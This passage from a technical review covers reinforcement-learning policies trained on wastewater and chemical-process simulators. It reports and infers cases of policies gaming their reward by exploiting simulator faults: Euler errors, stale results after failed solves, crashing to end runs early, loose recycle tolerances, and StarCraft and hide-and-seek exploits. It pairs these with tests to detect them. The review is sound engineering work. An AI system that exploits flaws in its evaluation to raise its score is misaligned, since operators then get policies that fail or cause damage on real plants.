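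Mohammadi and colleagues then ran each model as a simulator, feeding its predictions back in as inputs, from starting points in four seasons. The errors fluctuated but were notably larger late in the runs than early, which they attribute mainly to compounding error. The predictions of the LSTM and the linear models drifted towards constant values and stopped reproducing the plant's dynamics. The transformers' predictions kept changing but often reached the wrong values, and in the spring run one transformer's predictions swung well beyond the real readings. None of the six models was best throughout, and none reproduced the sudden changes in the data, some of which may have been sensor faults.

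In a follow-up, *Improved Long Short-Term Memory-based Wastewater Treatment Simulators for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues made two changes to the LSTM. After the usual one-step training, they trained it further on its own predictions. The model simulated a stretch of the record, and training reduced its error over the whole stretch. The best version used stretches with random starting points and random lengths from 10 to 480 steps. They also replaced squared error with a measure that can weight a curve's shape and timing separately.

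They tested the result on 365 one-day runs of 1,440 steps each, spread over a year. The table gives the mean squared error and the *dynamic time warping* distance, which compares two curves after stretching or compressing time to line them up.

| | Squared error before | Squared error after | Warping distance before | Warping distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 0.92 | 0.52 | 326 | 4.4 |
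| June | 1.94 | 0.64 | 614 | 4.9 |
| November | 0.07 | 0.57 | 90 | 4.6 |
| December | 0.12 | 0.71 | 88 | 5.2 |

The warping distance fell by almost 99% over the year, but squared error fell by less than half. Squared error rose sharply in winter, and in November it was more than seven times as large as before. This may be partly because the best version gave all the weight to shape and none to timing. Timing matters for control because a simulator that puts a phosphate peak at the wrong hour rewards the policy for dosing at the wrong hour.

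### A thousand steps at Avedøre

*Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) describes CCSS-RS, a simulator designed specifically for long runs and fitted to two years of records from the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen. The readings were taken at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes, and 43% of the values were missing. Given a plan of future actions, the simulator uses 512 steps of history to predict ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide, oxygen and suspended solids for up to 1,000 steps, about 33 hours.

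Over 10,000 test runs of 1,000 steps, the model's root-mean-square error was 0.696, compared with 1.155 for the better of two existing models. On a separate sample of 5,000 runs, lengthening the runs from 100 to 1,000 steps raised the error by only a third, from 0.496 to 0.661. The error for ammonium was 0.82 mg/L, and normal values range from 0.1 to 12 mg/L. Predictions of ammonium, nitrate and oxygen stayed more accurate throughout the 33 hours than repeating the last known value, but those of nitrous oxide and suspended solids did not. The tests required complete readings for all 1,000 steps, which only 4.4% of the candidate periods had. These periods may not be typical, because gaps in the readings at Avedøre are more common in some phases of treatment than in others.

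Simethy and colleagues removed three parts of the design one at a time, and retrained the model three times after each removal, to find out which parts mattered.

| Part removed | What it does | Increase in error at 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Regime switching | Uses different dynamics for different phases of treatment | 5.2% |
| Innovation forcing | Feeds planned actions and outside influences directly into the simulated state at every step | 11.0% |
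| Semigroup consistency | Makes one long prediction agree with two shorter ones in sequence | 11.7% |

Removing any of the three parts made almost no difference at 100 steps, the shortest run tested. Regime switching had no noticeable effect until after about 300 steps. An engineer comparing these designs only on short predictions would have had no reason to keep any of the three parts, including the one that strengthens the model's response to actions.

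### Accurate runs with the wrong response

A model that is accurate over long runs can still mislead a policy if it was tested on closed-loop data. The tests at Agtrup and Avedøre both gave the simulator the plant's recorded actions, many of which a controller had chosen in response to the same readings that the simulator was supposed to predict. In the phosphate example, the equation with the wrong sign would pass such a test perfectly, however long the run, because the phosphate level can be inferred from the recorded doses, and it would fail only when a policy chose different doses.

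The simulator CCSS-RS responds to changes in the oxygen target in a way that could be an error of this kind. Bacteria in the treatment tanks use oxygen to convert ammonium into nitrate, so a higher oxygen target would normally reduce ammonium. Simethy and colleagues raised and lowered the target by 0.2 mg/L in two test periods and kept the other future inputs as recorded. Raising it increased predicted ammonium by 0.5 to 1.4 mg/L, and lowering it reduced predicted ammonium by 1.1 to 2.3 mg/L. The direction was the same in both periods, after 300 steps and after 1,000. When they used the simulator to rank eight operating plans in another period, the two plans with higher oxygen targets came last.

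Several explanations are possible. Ammonium measurements help regulate treatment at Avedøre, so the records may link high oxygen targets with high ammonium, just as the phosphate example links high doses with high phosphate. The experiment also kept blower airflow at its recorded values, although a higher target would normally increase it. Simethy and colleagues suggest that alternating between aerated and unaerated phases could change the balance of reactions, and they describe the responses as "learned associations, not causal guarantees". They did not test which explanation is right. Making short, randomly timed changes to the oxygen target on the plant would help to find out.

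They propose the simulator as an aid for engineers who compare plans, with an operator reviewing the results, and did not train a policy on it. If someone did, a reward for low ammonium and a charge for electricity would both push the policy towards less oxygen. If the plant responded normally, the policy would save energy but ammonium would rise.

### Restricting the use of the simulator

An engineer comparing eight plans can choose ones that resemble past operation, but training doesn't restrict a policy in this way. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) describes a typical setup, in which one fitted model predicts outflow from pump power and another predicts the tank level from that outflow. Each simulated run starts at a random level, and the pump power the policy chooses then affects every later level, whether or not the plant's records include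 similar conditions.

DeepThermal limits this freedom. Its simulator is a neural network with separate blocks for grinding coal, burning it and circulating steam. During training, the program takes a batch of real records, runs the policy in the simulator for a few steps from the recorded states, and checks each simulated step twice.

The first check measures how sensitive the prediction is. The program adds small random changes to the state and action and calculates how much the predictions vary. If they vary more than a set threshold, it discards the step. The second check estimates how common that combination of state and action is in the records, using another neural network. The program leaves common combinations unchanged and reduces the reward $r$ for rare ones to

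$$\frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,(l_p - p)},$$

where $p$ is the estimated density of the combination, $l_p$ is the threshold below which it counts as rare, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$, the value used in benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. (Dividing works as a penalty because the rewards are always positive.) Finally, the program mixes the simulated steps with real records and trains the policy on both.

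Zhan and colleagues report the thresholds and run lengths only for benchmark tests on simulated robots, where runs lasted one or five steps. Some of the benchmark data came from a single half-trained policy and, like plant records, contained little variety. The table gives returns on these narrow data sets, including returns for the method in Janner and colleagues' *When to Trust Your Model*. That method also uses short simulated runs but has neither check.

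| Simulated robot | Average run in the records | Janner and colleagues' method | DeepThermal's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 3,953 | 3,234 | 5,970 |
| Hopping | 1,022 | 140 | 1,264 |
| Walking | 498 | 583 | 3,649 |

Without the checks, the policy did worse than the records on two of the three robots. The methods also differ in other ways, so the checks may not account for the whole improvement. On the hopping robot, a method that used no simulator reached 1,752. Varying the thresholds on the running robot tested the checks more directly. Stricter thresholds worked better with the narrow data, and looser ones with more varied data.

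At two of the power stations, operators followed the policy's recommendations in six tests, most about an hour long. The peak gain in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. The tests compared each unit with its own starting point, not with a policy trained without the checks, so they do not show how much the checks contributed.

The two checks catch different errors. The imaginary reactor surrogate that levels off at 326 K would pass the sensitivity check, since a flat prediction hardly reacts to small changes in its inputs. The density check would penalise it, because the records contain almost no data near that temperature. In the phosphate example, the density check would penalise the policy for stopping the dose at high phosphate, a combination the controller never produced. But it would not correct the sign of the effect, so training would still favour slightly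 lower doses than the controller's and would keep lowering them until the penalty outweighed the predicted benefit.

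## Can a policy exploit the numerical methods and property data inside a simulator?

A first-principles simulator can contain the right equations and still reward physically impossible behaviour. It solves the equations approximately and calculates densities, boiling points and similar properties from fitted formulas. The solutions and the formulas can both be inaccurate at particular settings, and training can find those settings. Researchers have documented many cases in physics simulators for animation and robotics but very few in process simulators, so the argument for chemical plants rests mostly on how the software works.

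### A reaction that creates matter

Suppose a tank holds 1.0 mol/L of reactant A, which decays into product B at a rate of $k = 3$ per minute. The simplest way to simulate this is the *explicit Euler* method, which calculates the reaction rate at the start of each time step and holds it constant until the end. With a step $h$ of 0.5 minutes, the product made in the first step is

$$h\,k\,A = 0.5 \times 3 \times 1.0 = 1.5 \text{ mol/L}.$$

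The tank now holds 1.5 mol/L of product and −0.5 mol/L of reactant. The total is still 1.0 mol/L, and in the next step the negative reactant would turn some of the product back into reactant. But negative concentrations cause trouble elsewhere in the program, so programmers may reset them to zero. The reset creates 0.5 mol/L of matter, and the product stays at 1.5 mol/L. The exact product concentration is $1 - e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.78 mol/L.

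| Rate $k$ (per minute) | Product in the simulation (mol/L) | Exact product (mol/L) | False product (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.86 | 1.14 |

A policy that can heat the tank can raise $k$. Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 makes 0.09 mol/L more product in a real tank but 0.50 mol/L more in the simulation. If the extra heat costs as much as 0.2 mol/L of product is worth, heating loses money in the real tank but makes money in the simulation. In a tank with continuous feed, the policy can gain the extra product that exists only in the simulation again whenever fresh reactant arrives.

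Halving the time step exposes the error, because the product at $k = 3$ falls from 1.5 to 0.94 mol/L. A mass balance also exposes it, since 1.0 mol/L of reactant cannot make 1.5 mol/L of product. But the balance detects an error only where the reset has created matter. At $k = 1$ the reactant never goes negative and the balance closes, yet the product is 27% too high. A second solver catches both errors. The *implicit Euler* method, which uses the rate at the end of the step, gives 0.6 mol/L at $k = 3$. That is too low, but the gap between 0.6 and 1.5 mol/L shows that the step is too long, even without the exact answer.

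### Exploits in physics simulators

Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary the best-scoring candidates, exploited numerical errors in simulators decades ago. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures. Sims used the Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when movement was fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

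In later work by Cheney and colleagues, soft robots evolved bodies that made the solver less accurate. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the long steps let them sink into the floor before the program detected the contact. The program then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and they travelled by vibrating. The heated tank is similar, because a faster reaction makes a fixed time step less accurate.

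A numerical error in a simulator can give a dangerous action the best score. In a 1997 example, Feldt evolved controllers for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Some controllers produced a braking force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, so the simulation recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave a perfect score.

*AI Finds A Way* describes reinforcement-learning policies that exploited similar faults while playing hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. The hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall. The seekers rode on top of boxes because the engine let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

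### The process record

The plainest statement of this problem in process control comes from *SMPL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a library of five simulated manufacturing processes, including penicillin fermentation and a cooled reactor. The paper reports that reinforcement-learning algorithms "tend to exploit the simulators" and that the simulations can break or reach undefined states outside their reliable region. It doesn't describe any particular exploit, so it is unclear whether the solvers, the equations or something else was at fault. There appears to be no detailed published case of a policy exploiting a numerical or property error in Aspen Plus, HYSYS or DWSIM, three well-known process simulators.

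This may be partly because few studies have used such software. *Deep reinforcement learning for process design* (Gao and Schweidtmann, 2023) reviewed 17 studies. Eleven used simplified "short-cut" models, and only two used Aspen Plus. The studies were about choosing equipment and operating settings for new processes, not controlling running plants. They are still relevant because a controller trained on the same software would depend on the same solvers and property data.

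A policy might be able to exploit the PC-Gym library's model of potassium sulfate crystallization, in which it controls the temperature. Crystals should grow when the solution holds more salt than its solubility allows and dissolve when it holds less. In the equations that Bloor and colleagues give, the growth rate is proportional to $(S^2)^{0.95}$, where $S$ is the concentration minus the solubility. Squaring $S$ avoids raising a negative number to a fractional power, but it also removes the sign, so crystals grow even when they should dissolve.

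Suppose $S$ is 2.7 at 40 °C. Heating the solution to 50 °C raises the solubility and changes $S$ to −14.5. Real crystals would start to dissolve, but in the printed equations they grow about 40 times as fast as before. If the task required larger crystals, a policy could produce them by heating the solution. Bloor and colleagues report no policy that did this, and the library's code may differ from the printed equations.

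### Failed calculations

A process simulator solves its equations by successive approximation and sometimes finds no solution. Whether a policy can exploit this failure depends on how the training program handles it.

A simulator may keep the results of its last successful calculation when a later one fails. Suppose a policy sets a distillation column's *reflux ratio*, which determines how much condensed vapour returns to the column. More reflux gives a purer product but uses more steam. At a ratio of 3, the calculation succeeds and gives a purity of 96%. The policy then sets the ratio to 1, the calculation fails, and the results table still shows 96%. If the simulator calculates the steam cost from the new ratio, the policy appears to make a 96% pure product with very little steam.

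No process study in the record describes a policy exploiting a simulator's numerical methods or property data, so this mechanism is an inference. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Synthesis*, Midgley (2020) trained a policy to design distillation columns in the simulator COCO. The published algorithm runs the simulation and then calculates the reward, with no separate step for a failed run, so it is unclear what reward a column would have received if its simulation had failed.

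van Kalmthout, Midgley and Franke (2022), in *Synthesis of separation processes with reinforcement learning*, did a similar study in Aspen Plus and charged the policy €10 million for a flowsheet error. They also charged €5 million for results that made no physical sense, such as a condenser that heated or a reboiler that cooled. (Their cost formulas can give a heating condenser a negative area.) The average profit was €384 million in one training run and €457 million in another, so a €10 million charge would not have deterred the policy if failed columns had kept earlier revenue.

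Errors were rare, however, occurring in 0.01% of simulations in the first training run and 0.03% in the second. Many more simulations converged with warnings, 23.8% in the first run and 35.4% in the second. The second run also had the higher average profit, but van Kalmthout and colleagues changed a training setting between the two. They do not report profits separately for simulations with warnings, which would show whether the policy was gaining from doubtful solutions.

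*AI Finds A Way* describes policies that exploited a fallback while learning to fight battles in *StarCraft II*. The policies moved their units out of the area that the training program controlled, and the game's own computer player took over and fought well. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going to plan until they looked at the behaviour.

### Runs that end early

A failed calculation can also raise a policy's return by ending the run early. Suppose a reactor policy loses 1 point at each of 60 steps because it is far from its target, and loses 20 points if the simulator crashes. Crashing in the first step gives a return of −21, whereas completing the run gives −60. The simulation ends at the crash, but operators of a real plant would still have to deal with an unfinished batch or a shutdown.

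*Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) warns that a policy may exceed a motor's limits for this reason if the penalty is too small. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates the effect on a simulated pendulum. When every step gives a negative reward, ending the run early becomes a local optimum, where small changes to the policy only lower the return.

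Scaling rewards down instead of ending a run early can cause the same problem. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) discusses a method that multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ rises towards 1 as a robot violates a constraint more seriously. This reduces penalties by the same factor as the rewards for doing the task, so a policy can escape a penalty by breaking a constraint. The proposed solution is to make every reward zero or positive, so that a policy gains nothing by shrinking its rewards or ending the run.

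Process studies have guarded against policies that end a run early to gain reward, but they have not reported a policy that did so. Zhang and colleagues made the penalty for a failed run at least as bad as the lowest return possible in a complete run. In their cooled reactor, the penalty was −1,000 for runs of up to 100 steps. Three algorithms still failed in every test, but they could not have gained reward by ending runs early, because no complete run could have scored worse.

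In *Flowsheet synthesis through hierarchical reinforcement learning and graph neural networks* (2022), a failed calculation ended the run with a score equivalent to −€10 million. Losses from completed designs were divided by ten, so a crash scored better than a completed design only if that design lost more than €100 million. *Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning* (2023) used the same penalty with the simulator DWSIM. Without pre-training, its policy produced mostly infeasible designs in the first 3,500 of 10,000 runs, so the treatment of failures affected much of its training.

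### Recycle streams

Many plants send unreacted material back to the reactor. To calculate this recycle flow, a steady-state simulator typically starts with an estimate, calculates the flow that results from it, and repeats until the two values differ by no more than a set amount, called the *tolerance*.

Suppose a plant receives 100 kmol/h of fresh reactant, 5% of the material entering the reactor turns into product, and the rest is recycled. The solver guesses a recycle flow $r$, calculates a new value of $0.95(100 + r)$, and repeats until the two differ by less than a tolerance of 1%. The correct recycle is 1,900 kmol/h, which gives 100 kmol/h of product. If the solver starts from 2,300 kmol/h, the recycle at the previous setting, the new value is 2,280, and the solver stops because the difference is only 0.9%. With a recycle of 2,300 kmol/h, the simulated reactor receives 2,400 kmol/h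 and makes 120 kmol/h of product from 100 kmol/h of feed.

A 1% tolerance permits a 20% error in the product here because each repetition removes only a twentieth of the error in the recycle. A policy could exploit this by choosing a setting that needs a large recycle and then switching to one that needs less. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01% would limit the false product to about 0.2 kmol/h. Comparing the plant's total inflow with its total outflow would reveal the error.

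This mechanism is also an inference. The closest process study, *Context is all you need* (2026), used AI agents to set up simulations in a program called Chemasim. Good estimates of the recycle streams helped the calculations converge, but the agents could not yet handle a process whose mass balance did not close. The study reports this as a difficulty in building simulations and gives no sign that an agent benefited from it.

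### Properties outside their range

Formulas for properties and reaction rates are often reliable only near the data used to fit them. Zhang and colleagues warn that many equations in their library are empirical and could be badly distorted outside their range, so they recommend keeping actions and states within fairly narrow limits.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an evolutionary algorithm that searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that physicists had checked thoroughly. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point, a case that the model did not cover. After the physicists corrected the model, the algorithm found another impossible arrangement.

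A study of a polyol process at Dow shows where a similar problem could arise in chemical production. In *Control of A Polyol Process Using Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Rendall and colleagues trained a policy on a detailed simulation of a batch reactor. Within the original limits on feed rates and temperature, the policy closely matched a known optimum and the plant's past operation. When they raised the upper limits, the policy shortened the batch by 18% by feeding the reactants faster and pausing to let them react.

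Zhu and colleagues say this agrees with their prior knowledge, and the improvement may well be real. But all of it comes from operating outside the original limits, and they report no plant test of it. Checking the reaction rates and heat removal at the higher feed rates would help rule out exploitation.

### A hidden azeotrope

Missing data can make an impossible separation look easy. Distillation works because one liquid evaporates more readily than another. For liquids 1 and 2, their *relative volatility* at moderate pressure is approximately

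$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma_1 P_1}{\gamma_2 P_2},$$

where $P$ is the vapour pressure of each pure liquid. The *activity coefficients* $\gamma$ describe how mixing changes each liquid's tendency to evaporate. A simulator calculates them from interaction parameters fitted to each pair of chemicals. If the parameters for a pair are missing and the program sets them to zero, both coefficients may become 1.

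At about 78 °C, ethanol has roughly 2.3 times the vapour pressure of water. Without interaction parameters, $\alpha$ is therefore about 2.3 in every mixture, and a tall enough simulated column can reach any purity. In real mixtures, $\alpha$ falls to 1 at about 96% ethanol by weight. The vapour then has the same composition as the liquid (an *azeotrope*), so ordinary distillation at that pressure cannot purify the mixture further. A policy rewarded for 99% ethanol would add reflux until the simulated column reached that purity, but in the real column the added reflux would use more steam and the ethanol would never reach 99%.

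This case is also inferred. Midgley used hydrocarbon mixtures that behave almost ideally, as did van Kalmthout and colleagues, so missing parameters would have mattered little. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) used a task that involved azeotropes, and the policy learned to build processes that could separate them.

### Jumps between liquid and vapour

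An *equation of state* relates a fluid's pressure, temperature and volume. Many simulators use cubic equations, which can have three solutions for volume at the same pressure and temperature. *Thermodynamic modeling for numerical simulations* (2022) explains that the smallest solution normally represents liquid and the largest vapour, while the middle one has no physical meaning. A program can choose between liquid and vapour by comparing their Gibbs energies, because the stable state has the lower one. A simpler rule is to always take the largest solution.

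The two rules disagree near condensation. In the van der Waals equation, the oldest cubic equation of state, a fluid at 90% of its critical temperature (above which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct) should condense at about 65% of its critical pressure. The simpler rule keeps it as vapour up to about 72%, where the vapour solution disappears and the calculated volume suddenly drops. At 70% of the critical pressure, the simpler rule gives a volume about 3.2 times too large.

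A compressor policy rewarded for high pressure and penalized for liquid could operate in this gap without incurring the penalty. Droplets would form in the real compressor and could damage it. No process study reports such a policy, but process simulation routinely involves choosing between an equation's solutions. *A Novel Perspective Process Simulation Framework Based on Automatic Differentiation* (2023) uses conditional logic to do this for the Soave–Redlich–Kwong (SRK) equation, and *Confronting the thermodynamics knowledge gap* (2023) notes that more complicated equations sometimes have more than three solutions.

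### Perfect sensors and valves

Training models often omit the limits of real instruments. Zhang and colleagues list several omissions in their own library, including realistic variation between batches, the cost of measuring some concentrations, and limits on how much an action can change from one step to the next.

In PC-Gym's cooled reactor, a policy can change the cooling-water temperature by the full 7 K in a single 25-second step, and the benchmark reward does not penalize the change. If real cooling water approached its new temperature with a time constant of one minute, it would complete only about a third of the change within the step. A policy that relied on rapid changes would then respond too late and might make the reactor temperature swing. This is an inference too, since Bloor and colleagues did not test slower cooling.

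In *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka trained a policy on a simulator of a vinyl acetate plant. After a sudden rise in the pressure of the ethylene feed, the policy restored the vaporiser's pressure in a few minutes by adjusting a PID controller's target once a minute. With a fixed target, the PID controller had not restored the pressure after 30 minutes. Both results came from the training simulator, so it is not known how much of the advantage would remain with slower valves or less accurate sensors.

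If a simulator omits wear on equipment, a policy trained in it can cause damage even when the simulator's predictions are right. *AI Finds A Way* describes a policy that controlled the magnets of a real fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and the team retrained the policy without access to those coils.

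### Tests for each fault

Most of these faults have a simple test, but each test can miss something.

| Fault | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time step too long | Halve the step, or use another solver | Errors in code that both versions share |
| Old results kept after a failure | Clear the results and solve again from several starting points | Poor solutions that every starting point reaches |
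| Reward for ending early | Compare an immediate crash with the worst complete run | Shutdown costs missing from the reward |
| Loose recycle tolerance | Tighten it a hundredfold and check the mass balance | Wrong reaction rates, which can still conserve mass |
| Property formula used outside its range | Record the conditions in each rollout and try a second property package | Two packages fitted to the same data |
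| Missing interaction parameters | List the missing pairs and compare predictions with measured boiling data | Azeotropes at pressures without measurements |
| Wrong liquid or vapour solution | Compare Gibbs energies and vary the pressure in small steps | Errors in the equation of state itself |
| Perfect instruments | Add delays, noise, sticking valves and limits on movement | Instrument faults that nobody thought to add |

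Engineers who try a second property package should keep the solver the same so that they can attribute any difference to the package. *Influence of Ideal, Cubic, and Multiparameter Helmholtz Equations of State* (2026), a study of gas bearings, used the same solver with several equations of state. It recommends SRK where errors of about 1% relative to the most accurate equation are acceptable, and the most accurate equation close to condensation. If a plant policy's return fell sharply after such a change, that would suggest the policy depends on details of the property model.

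To test the solver, engineers can keep the equations the same and change the numerical method. PC-Gym already uses one method for the simulated plant and another for its NMPC controller, so running a policy's actions through both would be an easy check. A model needs to pass more than one kind of test, however. *CRAFTS* (2026), which describes AI agents that build process simulations, requires each model to meet structural, physical, numerical and solver criteria at the same time.

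The tests should include the trained policy's own rollouts as well as ordinary operating conditions. In the Euler example, a rate of 0.2 per minute gives 0.100 mol/L of product, close to the exact 0.095, so an engineer who checked only that rate would accept the 0.5-minute step. After correcting a fault, engineers need to retrain the policy and repeat the tests, because retraining may reveal another fault, as the search for carbon structures did.

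## Do hybrid models, which join physical laws with plant data, leave less to exploit?

The physical laws in a hybrid model can rule out some false gains, such as product made without raw material, but a policy can still exploit errors in the part fitted to data. How much the policy can gain from these errors depends on where the fitted part enters the equations.

A small tank in which reactant A turns into product B illustrates the main hybrid designs. The feed contains 1 mol/L of A and no B, and liquid stays in the tank for 10 minutes on average.

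### A learned rate inside the balances

Engineers usually know the flows into and out of a tank much better than they know the reaction rate. HILO-MPC's *CSTR Reactor*, a worked example for a control software library, therefore keeps the balances and lets a neural network supply the rate $r$:

$$\frac{dC_A}{dt} = \frac{C_{\mathrm{in}} - C_A}{\tau} - r, \qquad \frac{dC_B}{dt} = -\frac{C_B}{\tau} + r$$

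Here $C_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the concentration of A in the feed and $\tau$ is the average time in the tank. Adding the two equations gives

$$\frac{d(C_A + C_B)}{dt} = \frac{C_{\mathrm{in}} - (C_A + C_B)}{\tau}.$$

The network's predicted rate cancels out, so the total concentration settles at 1 mol/L whatever that rate is. A policy therefore can't get more matter out of the model than it feeds in.

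The balances do not keep the concentrations positive, however. At steady state $C_B = \tau r$, so a predicted rate of 0.15 mol/L per minute gives 1.5 mol/L of product and −0.5 mol/L of reactant. If the program then resets the negative value to zero, it creates matter, as in the Euler example. Writing the rate as $r = k\,C_A$ and letting the network supply only a non-negative $k$ prevents this, because the reaction stops when the reactant runs out. The steady product concentration is then

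$$C_B = C_{\mathrm{in}}\,\frac{k\tau}{1 + k\tau},$$

which is below 1 mol/L for every $k$.

A policy can still exploit a wrong $k$. Suppose the records stop at 350 K, where $k$ is 0.1 per minute and the tank makes 0.50 mol/L of product. At 360 K the true value is 0.19, which gives 0.66 mol/L, but the network extrapolates to 0.4, which gives 0.80 mol/L. If the extra heat costs as much as 0.2 mol/L of product is worth, heating to 360 K looks profitable in the model but loses money on the plant. The mass balance closes in both cases, so checking it would not reveal the error. But the balance does prevent the model from overstating the product at 360 K by more than 0.34 mol/L, however wrong $k$ is.

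An energy balance adds another restriction if it uses the same reaction rate. When a reaction releases heat, a model that overestimates the rate predicts too much heat as well as too much product, which discourages a policy from operating near a temperature limit. Underestimating the rate is the dangerous error, because the model then predicts too little heat and the policy may let the reactor get too hot.

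Balances can also help with closed-loop data. In the phosphate example, a heavy load led to both a high dose and high phosphate, so a fitted model could predict that dosing raises phosphate. If the plant measures the load, a balance gives the amount removed: 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 mg/L at doses of 1, 2 and 3 units. A network that predicts removal from the dose alone learns the correct effect, 0.5 mg/L per unit. But in these records the amount removed also equals the measured phosphate minus 1 mg/L. A network that takes phosphate as a second input could attribute all the removal to phosphate, and a policy trained on that network with a penalty for the cost of iron salt would stop dosing.

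Simethy and colleagues call hybrid models with mechanistic constraints a natural next step for their Avedøre simulator. In that simulator, a higher oxygen target raised predicted ammonium. Adding an ammonium balance alone might not correct this response. The model would probably also need a rule that more oxygen speeds up ammonium removal.

### A correction added to the output

*Sim-to-real* methods in robotics often leave the simulator as it is and correct its predictions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a survey of work on walking robots, gives the general form:

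$$x_{t+1} \approx f(x_t, u_t) + g_\phi(x_t, u_t)$$

where $f$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state and $g_\phi$ is a network that has learned from the simulator's past errors. This design can repair faults that a learned rate cannot, such as a stream missing from the balances. It can also break balances that were correct, because nothing ties the correction for A to the correction for B.

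Suppose the tank simulator is accurate at 360 K, but the network has no data there and adds 0.05 mol/L of product every minute without removing any reactant. Outflow carries away about a tenth of the surplus each minute, so the surplus levels off at about 0.5 mol/L. The model then predicts 1.16 mol/L of product from a feed that contains 1 mol/L of reactant. Training would strongly favor a policy that goes to 360 K, and no physical law in the model would limit the false gain.

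A hybrid model can keep the total amount of material correct if its network predicts only how much of chemical A turns into chemical B. The program then subtracts that amount from A and adds it to B. With several reactions, the network predicts one amount for each, and the program uses the reaction equations to calculate the change in every chemical. The model must still prevent negative concentrations, and the network can no longer compensate for a stream missing from the model.

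In long rollouts, a correction model may also have to use its own earlier predictions as inputs. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (2026), a study of power grids, uses a network that calculates each correction from recent ones. The study therefore considers training on the error over a whole simulated trajectory as well as on one-step errors.

### Parameters re-estimated from plant data

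The most restrictive design changes only the numbers in the simulator's equations. Engineers look for the parameters $\beta$ that make its predictions fit the plant's measurements $x$ best:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\| x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u_t; \beta) \right\|^2$$

If the simulator's equations conserve mass, they do so for any choice of $\beta$. The equations also restrict how the rate can change outside the range of the data. If $k$ doubles from 0.05 to 0.1 per minute between 340 and 350 K, the usual exponential law for reaction rates predicts 0.19 per minute at 360 K. Training on this simulator would therefore not reward a policy for the false gain that comes from a $k$ of 0.4.

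This works only if the law still holds at 360 K. In the one-setting reactor, the model left out a side reaction that began above 90 °C, and refitting it to records from below 90 °C would not have corrected the omission. *On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles* (2026) includes an acetone-cracking case in which the physical part of the model uses a constant $k$, on the assumption that too little is known about the effect of temperature. If a policy trained on that part alone were penalized for using heat, it would turn the heating down, because the model would predict no loss of reaction rate. Tuning the constant could not prevent this. The paper's method searches automatically for a suitable combination of physical and learned parts.

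Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twin Calibration with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, alternated between re-estimating a simulator and retraining the policy. They studied simulated cell cultures with up to 40 unknown parameters. Their program chose each experiment to reduce the uncertainty that mattered most for the return, and it penalised uncertain actions during training. It clearly outperformed a method that used Gaussian processes, which are flexible statistical models that do not include the biological equations. The program also chose experiments in its own way, so the equations may not account for the whole improvement.

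Zheng and colleagues also prove that the policy converges to the best one for the plant if the parameter estimates converge to their true values. The proof assumes that the plant obeys the simulator's equations for some set of parameters, so it does not apply if the simulator omits a reaction, however much data the engineers collect.

### Tests on a methanol column

Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka tested re-estimation on a real plant in *Sim-to-real transfer in reinforcement learning-based, non-steady-state control* (2022). Their framework uses three policies. The first adjusts the simulator's parameters until its outputs match the plant's readings. The second plans the operation in the simulator, starting from the estimated state. The third changes the planned actions during the operation when the plant departs from the prediction.

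The plant was a methanol–water distillation column that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators, and the simulator was the one trainees use. In *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022) report that they changed the product purity during operation and sprayed the column with water to imitate heavy rain. With the corrections, the operation went as planned. The test is valuable evidence because it used a real plant, but it does not show how the planned actions would have performed without corrections. The plan could therefore have relied on simulator errors that the last policy then made up for.

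In *Soft Sensors and Process Control*, a policy estimated the purity of the feed and two coefficients for heat loss to the air every five minutes. The researchers compared it with a network that learned to infer the same parameters directly from sensor readings, without running the simulator. The table gives the mean squared error in feed purity.

| Method | Training data | Error on 5 simulated days | Error on 1 real day |
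|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 200 simulated days | 12.15 | 3.98 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50 simulated and 25 real days | 9.54 | 2.28 |
| Direct inference | 200 simulated days | 82.75 | 299.11 |

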